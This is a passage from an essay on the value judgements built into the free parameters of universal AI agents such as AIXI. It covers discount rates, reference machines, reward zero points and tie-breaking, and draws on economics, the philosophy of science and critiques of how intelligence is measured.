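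The dispute over discounting has practical consequences. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change discounted future well-being by 0.1% a year, to allow for the chance that humanity won't survive. William Nordhaus, who wanted his model to match the returns people demand on their savings, used 1.5%. Well-being a century from now keeps about 90% of its weight at Stern's rate and about 23% at Nordhaus's.

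Kenneth Arrow gave one of the best-known defences of pure time preference in 1999, building on work by Tjalling Koopmans. If infinitely many generations count equally, even a tiny permanent gain outweighs almost any sacrifice made today, so every generation would have to live in poverty for the sake of the next. Hutter's immortal agents, which never stop preparing, are in much the same position. Arrow thought that morality can't demand this, and that people may give some priority to themselves and those close to them. Parfit himself saw some sense in discounting within a single life. He didn't think it irrational for a person to care less about who she will be in forty years, since she may be only weakly connected to that self.

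Arrow's argument seems to make a strong case for limiting what one generation owes to others. It is weaker as a defence of a constant discount rate, because favouring one's children and grandchildren gives no reason to prefer people born in 400 years to people born in 430. Parfit's argument about the self doesn't apply to benefits for other people.

An agent's discount function need not reflect a position in this debate. A factor of 0.99 per step produces the same choices whether the agent cares 1% less about each further step or expects a 1% chance of being switched off before it. This is again the trade-off between belief and preference, which Stern used deliberately in setting his rate. Ramsey's objection also concerns enjoyments, whereas AIXI's reward is a number that may represent points in a maze. The objection applies in full when the reward represents somebody's health or income.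 An agent that manages a health service with a factor of 0.95 per year gives patients treated in 50 years about 8% of the weight of patients treated now.

A designer who chooses a short horizon may still care about the future. Cohen and colleagues made BoMAI ignore everything after the current episode because they cared about what it might do to the outside world.

This framework can't weight all times equally for an agent that lives forever, because the weights must have a finite sum. Ramsey avoided the problem by adding up how far each moment fell short of "bliss", the best attainable level. That total is finite if the economy approaches bliss fast enough, but a universal agent has no guarantee of getting near the best level.

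### Values in science and in the word "intelligence"

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgements as part of their work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so somebody has to decide when it is strong enough, and that decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

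Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists needn't accept hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. AIXI comes close to Jeffrey's ideal scientist, since it never accepts an environment as true and only adjusts the weight it gives each one. But somebody has to accept that a particular reference machine is good enough to start with, and Rudner's argument applies to that decision. A biased machine matters far more in an agent that can do irreversible harm than in a program that compresses files.

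Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to earlier stages of research, such as the choice of methods and the classification of ambiguous data. She argues that values may help determine how much evidence is enough but may not serve as evidence themselves. A prior that assigns higher probability to pleasant worlds because they are pleasant breaks this rule.

The trade-off between weight and stakes makes the rule hard to enforce for agents. Suppose a designer thinks a cliff has a 1% chance of being deadly but wants the agent to be as careful as if the chance were 10%. The designer can raise the prior weight to 10%, or leave it at 1% and count everything that happens to the agent 11 times as much if the cliff is deadly. The agent makes the same choices either way. The second design is more honest because it keeps the agent's forecasts accurate and makes the designer's preference for caution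 explicit.

Measuring intelligence is also difficult because "intelligent" is a term of praise. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2022) calls intelligence a thick concept, meaning one that both describes and evaluates, like "open-minded" and "healthy". Values help determine which abilities count as intelligence. The paper identifies the same problem in benchmarks that compare machine-learning systems, where somebody has to select and weight the tasks.

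Researchers often try to avoid value judgments by turning a thick concept into a technical one. In psychology, the favourite candidate is *g*, a statistical factor that accounts for why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that *g* at best settles only the most general level of ability. Psychologists still disagree about how many narrower abilities there are and what to call them, and *g* itself may vary with the set of tests. A test's purpose also influences what it measures. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon, for example, designed theirs in 1905 to find pupils with learning difficulties.

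*The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) traces what people have used the concept of intelligence for. Aristotle thought that those who lacked reason were slaves by nature. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", tried to show that mental ability was inherited and explained success in life. Lewis Terman, who produced the Stanford version of Binet's test, expected it to reveal large racial differences, and Carl Brigham drew, and later disowned, racist conclusions from US Army test results. Cave takes no position on the science of general intelligence and says that this history doesn't discredit all mental testing. The history also can't show that a formula about Turing machines favours any group of people, but it does give a reason to name the formula's result carefully.

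Legg and Hutter knew this background and wrote that debates about intelligence tests become heated because they concern how we "measure and value humans". Their measure is another attempt to replace a thick concept with a technical one. It removes human judges and school subjects, but not every judgement of merit. In one of their examples, a stranger offers you twenty \$10 notes, one at a time, and hands over each note if you say "Yes". In the thirteenth round he will shoot you if you say "Yes" again. They consider "Yes" the more intelligent answer, and call it "dumb luck" if somebody survives because they were not intelligent enough to see the pattern. Most people would agree, but this is a judgement about which kind of success deserves credit. The universal prior builds this judgement into the score by giving more weight to environments that continue in simple ways.

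Leike and Hutter proved only that the score is relative to a reference machine, though they call it "entirely subjective", which sounds like the opposite of Legg and Hutter's "objective". Speed is also relative to a frame of reference, but physicists don't consult their values when they choose a frame. The analogy is imperfect because physicists can convert results between frames without loss, whereas AIXIs with different reference machines act differently.

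The philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls an empirical claim "mixed" if one of its terms presupposes a value judgement. "Long commutes reduce well-being" is mixed because one can test it only after deciding what well-being is. "This agent is more intelligent than that one" is also mixed if the weights are supposed to reflect which abilities matter. Legg and Hutter could instead claim only that one agent has a higher $\Upsilon$ on machine $U$ than another, which isn't mixed. They nearly do this at one point, saying that $\Upsilon$ is meaningful whether or not one considers it a measure of intelligence.

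Alexandrova doesn't think that mixed claims are unscientific. She asks researchers to state the value judgement openly, check whether the result holds under reasonable disagreement about it, and consult the people affected if it doesn't. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) similarly treats the value-laden assumptions in accounts of artificial general intelligence as choices open to legitimate disagreement, not as flaws. Unnoticed assumptions are the greater danger, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence warns that they can be embedded in theories and methods and given the authority of science.

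Researchers can run the check for disagreement on a formal measure. Vadinský in effect did so, though for technical reasons, when he varied the number of tape symbols and the ranking of the agents changed. A claim that one of these agents is simply more intelligent therefore needs either a defence of the chosen machine or narrower wording.

### One parameter at a time

Whether a setting expresses a value depends on what it stands for and why somebody chose it, so most of the free parameters may or may not express one.

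| Free parameter | No judgement of worth if | A judgement of worth if |
|---|---|---|
| Reference machine of an agent | the designer picks it for accurate forecasts, or for convenience | the designer picks it for the behaviour it produces |
| Reference machine of an intelligence scale | the score is only a technical quantity | the weights are meant to show which successes matter |
| Discount function | it states the chance that the agent survives | it gives equally certain benefits different weights because of their dates |
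| Lifetime | it records when somebody will switch the agent off | it leaves out later effects because they matter less |
| Content of the reward | the reward is an exercise, such as points in a maze | it says which results the agent should bring about in the world |
| Zero point of the reward | the agent always receives another percept | the designer uses it to make survival better or worse than death |
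| Rule for breaking ties | the tied actions differ in nothing that matters | the designer uses it to favour somebody whom the reward ignores |

Of these choices, an agent's reference machine is the hardest to classify as a belief or a value. Solomonoff's meteorologist, who builds the equations of air flow into the machine, is expressing a belief that can be tested against the next month's weather. BoMAI's penalty on memory is a mixed case. Cohen and colleagues argue that it leads the agent to an accurate model, but they chose it because it should also keep the agent from seeking power over the outside world. If two priors forecast equally well and a designer picks the one whose agent does less harm, the choice rests entirely on a value, even though the prior's weights still work as probabilities.

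A programmer who chooses an ordinary reference machine out of habit may not be making a value judgement. The resulting agent can still treat some people's interests as though they hardly mattered, because its prior gives little weight to the environments in which its actions affect them. The design is therefore not neutral, though it would be wrong to attribute this view to the programmer. A programmer who learns of the effect and leaves the machine as it is has made a choice about those people.

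The zero point works the same way. Aslanides's penalty for waiting in the maze would have given a mortal agent a reason to die. He presumably meant only to make the agent hurry, and no one would read the penalty as an opinion about whether the agent's existence was worth continuing. Tie-breaking rules can also matter. If two plans earn exactly the same reward but one injures a bystander whose welfare doesn't affect the reward, a rule that takes the first action in dictionary order determines whether the bystander gets hurt.
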